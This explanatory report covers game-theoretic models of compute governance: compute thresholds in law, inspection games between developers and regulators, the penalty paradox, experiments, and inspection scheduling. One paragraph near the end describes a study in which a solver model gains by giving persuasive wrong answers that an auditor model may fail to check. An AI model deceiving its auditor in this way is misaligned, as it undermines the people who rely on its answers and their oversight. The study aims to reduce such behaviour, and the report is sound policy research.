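# Game-theoretic models of compute governance

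## What is compute governance, and what does a game-theoretic model of it contain?

In compute governance, authorities regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by setting rules about computing power and checking that developers follow them. "Compute" means both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation they do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It applies to compute governance because a rule about compute only works if somebody checks, checking costs money, and a developer who would rather not comply can try to guess when the check will come. A game-theoretic model represents this situation in numbers or symbols so that researchers can work out what each side would do if it understood the other's position.

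### Why regulators look at training compute

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that processes a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This process is called a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. It is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

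Suppose one AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A data center with 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months to complete it.

The case for regulating AI through compute rests on this physical bulk. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues name four properties that distinguish compute from the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, because large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a finished model can share it. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography,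 the technique that prints the finest circuits.

All four properties have counterparts in the models. Detectability affects the chance that an inspection finds a hidden training run. Excludability lets a regulator withhold compute as well as money. Because compute is a quantity, a rule can state exactly what counts as a violation, and because the supply chain is narrow, a regulator has fewer firms to watch. However, seeing a data centre isn't enough to tell whether it is training a model, because the same building can serve millions of chatbot users and look much the same from outside.

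Many developers rent the chips they train on from a compute provider, such as a cloud service, so a regulator can also ask the provider for information. Sastry and colleagues discuss mandatory reporting by cloud providers and developers, an international register of AI chips, and ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data, though they disagree considerably about which of these would be desirable.

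Compute is a rough measure of danger. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with fewer operations, and Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised systems, such as those for military use, could pose major risks with little compute. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a compute threshold to serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they want some way to update the threshold.

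### Which thresholds are law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Europe and three American states have one in law. The US federal government had one but dropped it.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the EU's AI Office | in force |
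| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | transparency reports, incident reports; a published safety framework for large firms | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | similar duties, plus a disclosure statement for large firms | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large firms | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
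| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations | reports to the federal government | revoked 20 January 2025 |

The European threshold is the lowest. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Under recital 112 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider should declare a model by notifying the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it.

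California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold ten times higher and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into stages. It covers developers who have begun or finished such a run, and applies its heavier duties only to firms with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the State Senate, uses the same definitions. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it added an audit rule. Under the Senate-passed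 text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither auditor nor developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first working compute threshold anywhere, at 10^26 operations, according to Pistillo and colleagues. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office through Order 14148. A California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure and added a cost test of $100 million. It passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A later federal order set up a voluntary regime and left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover only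 developers who train above 10^26 operations, but the bill was still under revision in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, while the November outline would let stronger state laws survive.

These laws fit the models imperfectly. In the models, a developer "declares a training run", and the European notice comes close to that. California's duties mostly concern releasing a model, publishing a framework and reporting incidents. New York's disclosure statement identifies the company, its owners, its contacts and anything else the office requests, so it is closer to registering a developer than a run.

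The regulated group is small for now. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 at a handful, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would stretch any inspection budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to keep both the number and the metric open to change. California took some of that advice. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

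### The parts of a game

This example has one developer, with a run above the threshold, and one regulator. The developer chooses whether to declare or hide the run, and the regulator chooses whether to inspect. Each cell below lists the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second, in millions of dollars. The values are invented, and both payoffs are set to zero when the developer declares the run and the regulator does not inspect.

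| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer declares** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer hides** | −30, −2 | 10, −20 |

The players are everyone whose decisions affect the result. Treating the "regulator" as a single player is a simplification. In New York, for example, an office within the Department of Financial Services collects the filings while the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and the two may have different goals.

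A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. Hiding means carrying out an undeclared run. The developer might underreport its total or spread the work over several compute providers so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious. Inspecting might mean demanding customer records from those providers or sending auditors into a data centre. In practice, developers can also shrink the run to fit under the threshold or forgo it, but the table leaves out these choices.

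The payoffs are the numbers in the cells, and the model's conclusions depend mostly on them. Hiding saves the developer 10, a gain usually written as a letter, here *g*. This gain comes from avoiding compliance costs and delay. Compliance costs are lawyers, documentation, outside evaluators and, in Illinois, the auditor's bill. Avoiding delay is probably worth more to a firm in a close race, but outsiders can only guess how much it is worth.

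If the regulator inspects and finds the run, the developer keeps the gain of 10 and pays a penalty *F* of 40, which leaves 10 − 40 = −30. A fine alone would not be that large. New York's attorney general can recover at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, less than the gain even in this made-up example. Lost market access could make *F* large. Under the New York State Senate's text, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Crowell & Moring add that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. Exclusion from those markets would cost far more than 40, if an authority ever imposed it.

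For the regulator, an inspection costs *c* = 2 in staff and expert time. An undetected hidden run causes expected public harm of *H* = 20, which could represent a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The table also assumes, generously, that an inspection always finds a hidden run and always comes early enough to prevent the harm.

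Information is what each player knows when they choose. Here both know every number in the table, and neither sees the other's move. Real developers know their own *g* much better than any regulator does, and more elaborate models include this difference. The order of moves matters too. In the table, the players choose simultaneously, but a regulator could instead announce an inspection policy first and bind itself to it. Game theorists call this commitment, and it can change the result even when the payoffs stay the same.

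An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the top right cell, the developer declares and the regulator does not inspect. The developer would rather hide, which raises its payoff from 0 to 10. Once the developer hides, the regulator prefers to inspect, losing 2 instead of 20. Facing an inspection, the developer would rather declare and get 0 than hide and get −30. Once the developer declares, the regulator gains 2 by not inspecting, which leads back to the top right cell, so no cell is an equilibrium.

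The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. The regulator inspects some of the time and the developer hides some of the time. An AI regulator could choose its inspections at random, as tax authorities do with some audits. Few companies would decide at random whether to break the law, so the developer's probability makes more sense as the share of developers who hide, or as how likely the regulator thinks it is that a particular developer is hiding.

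Some questions need more than two players, so models add others. A compute provider decides whether to report a customer, weighing a possible fine for staying silent against the business it would lose by reporting. Rival developers matter because a two-month delay does a firm little harm if its rivals are delayed too, but a lot if it is the only one delayed. An auditor earns a fee, has a reputation to protect, and may want its contract renewed. When the players are states, the gain from hiding is a military or economic lead, and the penalty is whatever the other side can do in response before that lead becomes decisive.

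### Where the models come from

Very few published models directly represent monitored training, in which a developer may conceal a run and an inspector may miss it. Most writing on compute governance is policy analysis, law or engineering. Sastry and colleagues list the incentives for diversion, evasion and circumvention among the difficulties of compute governance, and game-theoretic models describe such incentives. Anyone who wants equations mostly has to borrow them from three other sources.

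Inspection theory is the oldest. It developed in the 1960s from work on verifying arms-control agreements, and it studies an inspector with limited resources who faces someone with a reason to cheat. The table above is a standard inspection game with AI labels. The mathematics applies to AI without trouble, but nobody has a record of hidden training runs from which to estimate how often an inspection would find one.

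Models of AI races and AI regulation include several AI developers, each trading safety against speed, and a government that rewards or punishes the result. They usually focus on how much care a developer takes, so they tend to represent concealment and detection as a single assumed probability, if they include them at all.

Arms-control theory deals with states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Each state has to decide whether joining a treaty is better than staying out, and an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that a compliant state has good reason to keep. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium, another physical input that governments track to control what people make from it.

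## Will a developer hide a training run if the regulator might inspect?

In the standard inspection game, the developer sometimes hides a training run. It does so just often enough that the regulator has reason to keep inspecting, and the regulator inspects just often enough that hiding brings no profit on average. Five numbers determine how often each side does this. Oddly, the model predicts that a higher penalty for hidden runs does not make them less frequent. Several researchers have tested this prediction on real people, who mostly don't behave that way.

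### The payoffs when an inspection can fail

In the earlier example, an inspection always finds a hidden run. Here it can miss one, so the model also includes a detection probability. The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | the developer's gain from hiding the run | 60 |
| F | the penalty if the regulator finds it | 300 |
| d | the chance that an inspection finds a hidden run | 0.8 |
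| k | the cost of one inspection | 5 |
| b | the harm that finding the run averts | 100 |

The real size of d depends on chips, power use and records, but here it is simply given. The five values produce these payoffs, with the developer's first in each cell:

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer declares** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer hides** | −180, −25 | 60, −100 |

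A developer that hides a training run and is inspected keeps the gain of 60 but has an 80 per cent chance of paying 300, so its expected payoff is 60 − 240 = −180. The regulator pays 5 for the inspection and has a 20 per cent chance of missing a run that does 100 of harm, so its expected payoff is −5 − 20 = −25.

As in the earlier example, no cell is an equilibrium. The developer still complies if inspection is certain, because the expected penalty dF = 240 exceeds the gain of 60, and the regulator still inspects if a violation is certain, because spending 5 averts an expected harm of db = 80.

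### How often the regulator inspects and the developer hides

Let q be the probability that the regulator inspects. A developer who hides expects G − qdF, and a developer who declares gets 0. The two are equal when

q* = G / (dF) = 60 / (0.8 × 300) = 25%.

The developer is willing to either hide or declare a training run only if the regulator inspects 25 per cent of the time. If the regulator inspected less often, the developer would always hide, and the regulator would respond by always inspecting. If it inspected more often, the developer would always declare, and the regulator would stop inspecting.

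Now let p be the probability that the developer hides. An inspection averts an expected harm of pdb and costs k, so the regulator is indifferent when

p* = k / (db) = 5 / (0.8 × 100) = 6.25%.

Suppose 80 runs cross the threshold. On average, developers hide five of them, and the regulator catches one of the five. The developer's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it always declared. The regulator loses an average of 6.25 per run, with 1.25 from inspection costs and 5 from the harm of hidden runs it misses.

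### The paradox of penalties

The formula for p* does not contain F. The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Change | Inspection rate q* | Hiding rate p* | Inspection cost per run | Harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.25% | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Penalty F doubled to 600 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0.63 | 5.63 |
| Gain G doubled to 120 | 50% | 6.25% | 2.50 | 3.75 |
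| Inspection cost k halved to 2.5 | 25% | 3.13% | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| Detection d halved to 0.4 | 50% | 12.5% | 2.50 | 10.00 |

Doubling the penalty does not reduce hiding once both sides adjust. At first, the regulator still inspects a quarter of runs, so a developer who hides faces an expected penalty of 120 against a gain of 60, and it stops hiding. The regulator's inspections then find nothing, so it cuts them back to save money. Once it inspects fewer than one run in eight, the gain from hiding exceeds the expected penalty again. The two sides settle at an inspection rate of one run in eight, with the same share of runs hidden as before. The regulator spends less on inspections but misses more of the hidden runs, and the extra harm exactly cancels the saving.

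Each player's probability must keep the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. The inspection rate therefore depends on the developer's payoffs, F and G, and the hiding rate depends on the regulator's, k and b. Both rates also depend on the detection probability. If hidden runs became more dangerous, raising b, developers would hide fewer of them because the regulator would have more reason to inspect.

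In 1989, the political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to crime. He was arguing against Gary Becker's 1968 economic model, in which an offender weighs the gain from a crime against a given chance of punishment. Tsebelis called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat the chance of being caught as fixed when it depends on another person's decision (recounted in Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*).

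The paradox applies only when the penalty is already large enough to deter a developer who is certain of an inspection. In the example, F must be above 75, since 0.8 × 75 = 60. Below 75, the developer always hides and the regulator always inspects, so raising the penalty from 50 to 100 would cut hiding from 100 per cent to 6.25 per cent. New York's cap of $3 million for a repeat violation would be far too low to deter a developer who stood to gain this much. A legislature that starts with small fines can still reduce hiding substantially by raising them.

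### What people do in the laboratory

Field studies of ordinary crime don't settle the matter, since some find that harsher punishment deters crime and others find no effect. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut ran the game in a computer laboratory and reported the results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the design in detail and offers an explanation for the results.

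The 196 participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and half potential thieves for all 30 rounds. Each round, it formed new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. Each thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one thief and earned 10 points for catching a theft. Inspections never failed. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Half the sessions began with the low fine and half with the high one.

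In the notation used above, G is 5, k is 5, b is 10, d is 1, and F is either 6 or 25. Theory therefore predicts that theft occurs in 50 per cent of cases under both fines, and that the inspection rate falls from 83 per cent to 20 per cent when the fine rises from 6 to 25. Each observed range below covers the middle half of the rounds.

| | Low fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
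| Theft, sessions starting with the low fine | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, sessions starting with the high fine | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, sessions starting with the low fine | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, sessions starting with the high fine | 54–64% | 42–56% |

When the fine rose, inspectors inspected less, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Thieves also stole less, which the theory rules out. Rauhut (2006) estimated in *Crime and Punishment*, a set of conference slides on the same experiment, that the high fine reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

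Rauhut and Junker's explanation is that people are only partly strategic. They simulated players whose choices mixed correct calculation with random noise. Without noise, the simulated players reproduced the paradox, and the more noise there was, the more a higher fine reduced theft. A roughly even mix came close to the human results. A milder version, in which players made random errors only in estimating what their opponents would do, never fitted those results. Rauhut and Junker concede that the simulation results depend heavily on the kind of noise they chose, so the figure of one half is not very reliable.

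The payoffs listed in the slides may explain part of the result. A point was worth 10 cents to a thief but only 2 cents to an inspector, so the fine rose from €0.60 to €2.50 for the thief, while an inspector was deciding whether to spend 10 cents for a chance at 20. Inspectors may have been slow to adjust because they had so little at stake. Rauhut also found that participants learned slowly, and fifteen rounds under each fine may not have been enough for their behavior to settle.

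The result suggests that a bigger penalty would make developers somewhat less likely to hide training runs, even as inspections fell. That is a larger effect than the formula predicts. But the subjects were students choosing whether to steal 50 cents, and they are probably a poor guide to a company with lawyers who study the regulator's budget. If punishment deters because people reason imperfectly about the inspector, it should deter such a company less.

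The formula also predicts that hiding falls when inspection becomes cheaper or more rewarding, and this prediction held up better when tested. In an experiment with 200 people, Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found that stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft and increased inspections. In theory, inspections shouldn't have increased, because an inspector's reward should affect only the thief's behaviour. People respond to their own payoffs as well as their opponent's, and in this case both responses help the regulator.

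*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who broke a rule with bonuses for people who kept it. In its version of the game, theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them, and fines did reduce violations in the laboratory. Theory can predict this only if the fine affects the inspector's payoff, because in a two-by-two game of this kind only the inspector's payoffs can change the violation rate.

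Large penalties can also be less effective than expected because, even after a successful inspection, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to punish. In a laboratory experiment by Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. Suppose that doubling F makes officials act on only three-quarters of the hidden runs they find. The effective detection probability would then fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and the higher penalty would increase the hiding rate from 6.25 to 8.3 per cent.

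### What changes when people copy each other

Few people compute equilibrium probabilities, so evolutionary game theory assumes instead that people copy whoever is doing better. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) applies this approach to a large population facing a single inspector. From time to time, a member of the population meets another at random and may switch to the other's behaviour if it had a higher payoff. The inspector sees the current crime rate and chooses the best inspection level in response.

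In their model, a higher fine does reduce violations, partly because the inspector keeps the money. Catching a violator both prevents a loss and brings in the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more attractive. If the regulator in the running example valued the fine of 300 as income, each detection would be worth 400 to it instead of 100, and the hiding rate would be 5 / (0.8 × 400), or about 1.6 per cent. Doubling the fine would lower the rate to about 0.9 per cent. This mechanism fails if the money goes to the general treasury and the inspecting office doesn't care about it.

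Rising inspection costs are the other reason, and they seem to fit AI better. The paradox in its pure form depends on a constant cost per inspection, which the basic game sets at 5. Kolokoltsov and colleagues let each additional inspection cost more than the one before. A regulator with only a few qualified engineers faces rising costs because it has to pay more to find the next one. Suppose the marginal cost rises in proportion to the inspection rate and is 5 at a rate of 25 per cent. Doubling F still halves the inspection rate to 12.5 per cent, but another inspection then costs only 2.5. The regulator is therefore willing to inspect even when fewer runs are hidden, and the hiding rate falls to 3.1 per cent.

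In this model, imitation leads the population to settle at the same equilibrium rates that the formulas give. But if each extra inspection costs less than the last, a forward-looking inspector swings between hardly enforcing and cracking down, and crime rises and falls in response. The cost of each extra inspection might fall this way with automated monitoring, which is expensive to build and cheap to run.

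Kolokoltsov and colleagues also add a social norm. Breaking a rule is more uncomfortable when nearly everyone obeys it, and the discomfort drops sharply once violations become common. Two societies with the same fine can therefore have very different crime rates because their histories differ. If a government lowers the fine gradually, little happens until the fine passes a critical level, at which point violations jump. To bring them back down, the government has to raise the fine well above its original level. The mathematics assumes a large population, but the effect may be even stronger in a market with a handful of developers, where one known evader is a large share of the total.

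In a further version, the violator chooses how much to violate, and the fine is proportional to the amount. The equilibrium then determines only the average violation, so it is equally consistent with one developer hiding an enormous run and with ten developers each leaving a little out of their totals. The difference could be large for AI, because one hidden run far above the threshold might be dangerous in a way that ten small omissions are not, yet a proportional fine would be the same in total for both.

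### Does chance resolve the paradox?

Ishikawa and Fontanari claim to resolve the paradox by taking the number of players into account. Their model has separate populations of citizens and inspectors. Members of each copy more successful members of their own group, with a probability that depends on how much better the other person did. With infinitely many players, the crime and inspection rates rise and fall in endless cycles. When crime is common, inspecting is more rewarding, so it spreads. Crime then becomes unprofitable and declines, inspection declines in turn, and crime recovers.

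The paradox persists despite these cycles, because the crime rate averaged over a full cycle still equals the value from the old formula, which doesn't include the penalty. A high penalty can even make crime peak higher. In one example, the crime rate approaches 100 per cent at its peak because inspection has fallen so low.

When the number of players is finite and crime falls close to zero, the last few criminals may disappear by chance, leaving none for others to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, and measured how often crime died out. It nearly always did when the penalty was very high, because the cycle then brings crime close to zero and inspectors change their habits slowly. It also nearly always died out when the penalty was only just above the gain from crime, because almost every inspector then has to inspect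 to make crime unprofitable. The inspectors tend to get stuck in that habit, and the criminals disappear afterwards. Crime survived most often under moderate penalties.

So the size of the penalty matters again, though not linearly. If citizens vastly outnumber inspectors, the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on the initial crime rate. If that rate is above the old equilibrium, all the inspectors begin inspecting and crime dies out, but if it is below, they all stop and crime takes over completely. Ishikawa and Fontanari acknowledge that this seems to replace the old paradox with a new one.

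The resolution is hard to apply to AI developers. In the simulations, players only copy each other, so a behaviour that has vanished can never return. A developer can think of hiding a training run without seeing another developer do it, and a regulator that has stopped inspecting can start again. Imitation also requires players to see what others got away with, and they can't see a run that was successfully hidden. Inspectors react slowly under high penalties partly because of a modelling choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide every possible gain by the largest gain anywhere in the system, so a huge penalty for citizens makes the inspectors' rewards tiny by comparison and slows them down. Their populations are also much bigger than the group of firms that train above 10^26 operations, and most such firms face one office per jurisdiction, which has no fellow inspectors to imitate.

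The simulations are more useful as a warning about timing. The formulas describe the level at which behaviour settles, or its average, but a new regime may spend years away from that level. A regulator that finds nothing in its first two years and disbands its inspection team would start the kind of cycle the model describes.

A similar game can arise between AI systems, without any compute rules. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to solve problems and another to decide whether to audit the answers. The solver can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer, each audit reduces the auditor's reward, and under ordinary conditions the only equilibrium is mixed. The rate of wrong answers in that equilibrium depends on the auditor's rewards and not on the solver's punishment, so stronger punishment mainly leads to fewer audits. Agarwal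 and colleagues therefore adjust both sets of rewards throughout training. In a small programming system, this reduced false answers by up to 52 per cent compared with their best baselines. A government can't continually adjust the payoffs of developers and its own inspectors in this way, but the result supports the broader point that setting the penalty alone is not enough.

### What the basic game assumes

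The formulas assume that both sides know all five numbers. If the regulator inspects 25 per cent of runs because it believes the gain from hiding is 60, a developer that would actually gain 70 always hides, and one that would gain 50 never does. If the regulator knows how gains vary across the industry, it can settle on an inspection rate at which the developers with the most to gain, responsible for one run in sixteen, hide while the rest declare. Nobody has to choose at random in this version, which makes it easier to believe. The paradox remains, because doubling the penalty still halves the inspection rate and leaves the same developers hiding. If the regulator doesn't know how gains vary, it cannot find the right rate, and in a fast race the gains may change within months.

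The game allows only one kind of violation, with one level of harm, so a run just over the threshold counts the same as one a hundred times larger. It also leaves out false alarms. The developer can't shrink or forgo the run, so the game can't show whether stricter inspection would lead it to do either.

Each side also decides only once, whereas real developers train repeatedly. A firm that the regulator has caught can then expect more inspections. In the arms-control models that Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn built in the 1960s, which Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise, an inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods while the other side keeps count. Once the inspector has used the last one, the other side can cheat without being caught. During a three-month training run, the regulator has several chances to inspect, and the developer can notice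 each time no inspector comes.

Finally, the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate. Everyone knows it will cut back when inspections stop finding anything, which is why a higher penalty has so little effect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys games that allow commitment. If the regulator in the example could commit to inspecting slightly more than 25 per cent of runs, the developer would do best to declare every run.

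## What inspection rate and penalty should a regulator announce?

In the running example, a regulator that can commit to an inspection rate should announce one just above 25 per cent. Its loss is then about a fifth of what it would be if both sides chose simultaneously. It is harder to keep inspecting at that rate once everybody complies, and to set a penalty that doesn't deter honest developers, whom an inspector might accuse by mistake.

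### What the announcement is worth

Suppose the regulator announces that it will inspect 26 per cent of runs, and developers believe it. With a gain of 60, a penalty of 300 and an 80 per cent chance that an inspection finds a hidden run, a developer who hides expects, in millions of euros,

60 − 0.26 × 0.8 × 300 = −2.4.

A developer who declares gets 0, so every developer declares. The regulator spends 0.26 × 5 = 1.30 per run, and this falls towards 1.25 as the announced rate approaches 25 per cent. If it doesn't commit to a rate, it loses 6.25 per run. Over 80 runs, commitment cuts the regulator's loss from 500 to about 100 and the number of hidden runs from five to none. Commitment doesn't make developers worse off, because their expected payoff is zero either way.

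Announcing a rate that is too low is a much worse mistake than announcing one that is too high. At 24 per cent, developers still gain by hiding, so they all hide and the regulator loses 82 per run. Each percentage point above 25 adds only 0.05 per run to the regulator's loss. A regulator that is unsure how much developers gain from hiding should therefore choose a high rate. To deter hiding when the gain could be as high as 120, it would have to inspect half of all runs, for a loss of 2.50 per run. Even if it inspected every run, it would lose 5 per run, which is less than it loses without commitment.

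Commitment also makes larger penalties useful again. The table compares the regulator's total loss per run with and without commitment, changing one input at a time as before.

| Change | Rate to announce (just above) | Loss with commitment | Loss without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Penalty doubled to 600 | 12.5% | 0.63 | 6.25 |
| Gain doubled to 120 | 50% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
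| Inspection cost halved to 2.5 | 25% | 0.63 | 3.13 |
| Detection halved to 0.4 | 50% | 2.50 | 12.50 |

When the penalty doubles, a regulator that commits to its announced inspection rate can inspect half as often and still deter everyone, so it keeps the full saving from fewer inspections.

Avenhaus and colleagues call this arrangement inspector leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) credits Michael Maschler with observing in the 1960s that the inspector should announce essentially the same inspection rate it would use without commitment, and that the other side then stops cheating. At exactly 25 per cent, the developer is indifferent between hiding and declaring. It still declares in equilibrium, because the regulator could otherwise raise the rate slightly and make declaring strictly better.

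### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once every developer complies, the regulator could save 1.25 per run by secretly skipping every inspection. Developers can work this out, so a promise to inspect doesn't convince them, and both sides return to the equilibrium in which the regulator loses 6.25. Von Stengel notes that leadership requires the power to commit for this reason.

The temptation can also be political. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport recovered only about half their own cost in fines. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, points out that a single inspector would collect a lot of fines because many passengers would ride free, while checking everybody would bring in none. A compute inspectorate that deterred every hidden run would collect no penalties, and a finance ministry reviewing its budget might conclude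 that it was unnecessary.

The regulator can make its promise credible by choosing when to inspect at random, in a way that outsiders can check. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a device that calls for an inspection with a verifiable probability in each period. The developer must not see the result before choosing whether to comply. For a training run, the regulator could draw a number before the run begins, deposit it sealed with a court, and open it afterwards to prove that it followed the draw.

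Publishing the number of inspections is simpler but works only in a large industry. With 80 runs and an announced rate of 26 per cent, the regulator should carry out about 21 inspections, and a total of ten would be very unlikely by chance. With five runs, a regulator that followed the announced rate would still carry out no inspections 22 per cent of the time, so a record of none is weak evidence that it inspected less than it promised. Since only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, the regulator needs to let others check the draw itself.

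A legislature can also set a minimum inspection rate in law, so that the inspecting office can't choose a lower one, and set aside money that the office may spend only on inspections. Illinois has done something similar by requiring yearly audits of large developers, although an audit of declared activity wouldn't necessarily find an undeclared training run. Part of the trouble with Munich's ticket checks was that they weren't truly random. Avenhaus reports that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

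### Spreading a few inspections over a year

So far, the regulator has decided separately about each run. An office with a fixed budget may instead have a set number of visits to spread over a longer period, like the inspector in Dresher's arms-control model. Von Stengel solves this problem for any number of periods *n* and remaining inspections *m*. Let *r* be the developer's loss if it violates during an inspected period, as a multiple of its gain from an uninspected violation. While inspections remain but are fewer than the periods left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

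s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) r^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. With one inspection left, the formula reduces to 1 / (n + r).

Suppose a regulator can inspect once in four quarters, and a developer wants to hide at most one run in that year. In the running example, *r* is 180 / 60 = 3. The regulator should inspect in the first quarter with probability 1/7. If it hasn't yet inspected, the probability should rise to 1/6 in the second quarter, 1/5 in the third and 1 in the fourth. At the start of the year, the inspection therefore has a 14 per cent chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 57 per cent chance of falling in the last.

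If the regulator commits to this schedule, the developer complies until the inspection, after which it can hide a run with no risk of being caught. It hides a run in three years out of seven, so the expected harm is 43 a year. Without commitment, the developer also risks a violation before the inspection, and the expected harm rises to 79. Commitment therefore helps a regulator with a fixed number of visits, but it only delays the violation until the visits run out.

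The regulator can do better with the same budget by making a separate random draw each quarter, with a probability of inspection just above 25 per cent. This averages about one inspection a year. The developer never knows that the last inspection is over, so it never gains by hiding. The workload is uneven, however, because in about a quarter of years the regulator must make two or more inspections, and it needs a reserve to pay for them. Von Stengel mentions this possibility as an extension of his model, with a treaty that would fix an overall inspection frequency and a public randomisation device instead of a number of visits.

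A regulator that skipped inspection in the first quarter doesn't know whether the developer hid a run then. Von Stengel proves that the regulator's best schedule is the same either way, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the developer would have gained from it. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the most valuable theft is the one that completes the amount needed for a bomb. A developer might likewise gain most from the last hidden stage of a training programme. With a flat fine, the best schedule would depend on violations the regulator hadn't seen.

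### Who should lead?

Inspection theory takes it for granted that the inspector leads. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, treat this as a choice. They model AI governance as a Stackelberg game, the general name for a game in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. The firm chooses a strategy π, which determines how its AI performs on six measures, including robustness, fairness and security. The regulator chooses the rules ω. Together, the performance μ and the rules determine the firm's regulatory costs *c*. If the regulator leads, it solves

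minimise L(μ(π*), ω) over ω, where π* maximises J(μ(π), c(μ(π), ω)).

Here L is the risk to society and J is the firm's return. The regulator chooses the rules that minimise L, given that the firm will respond in its own interest.

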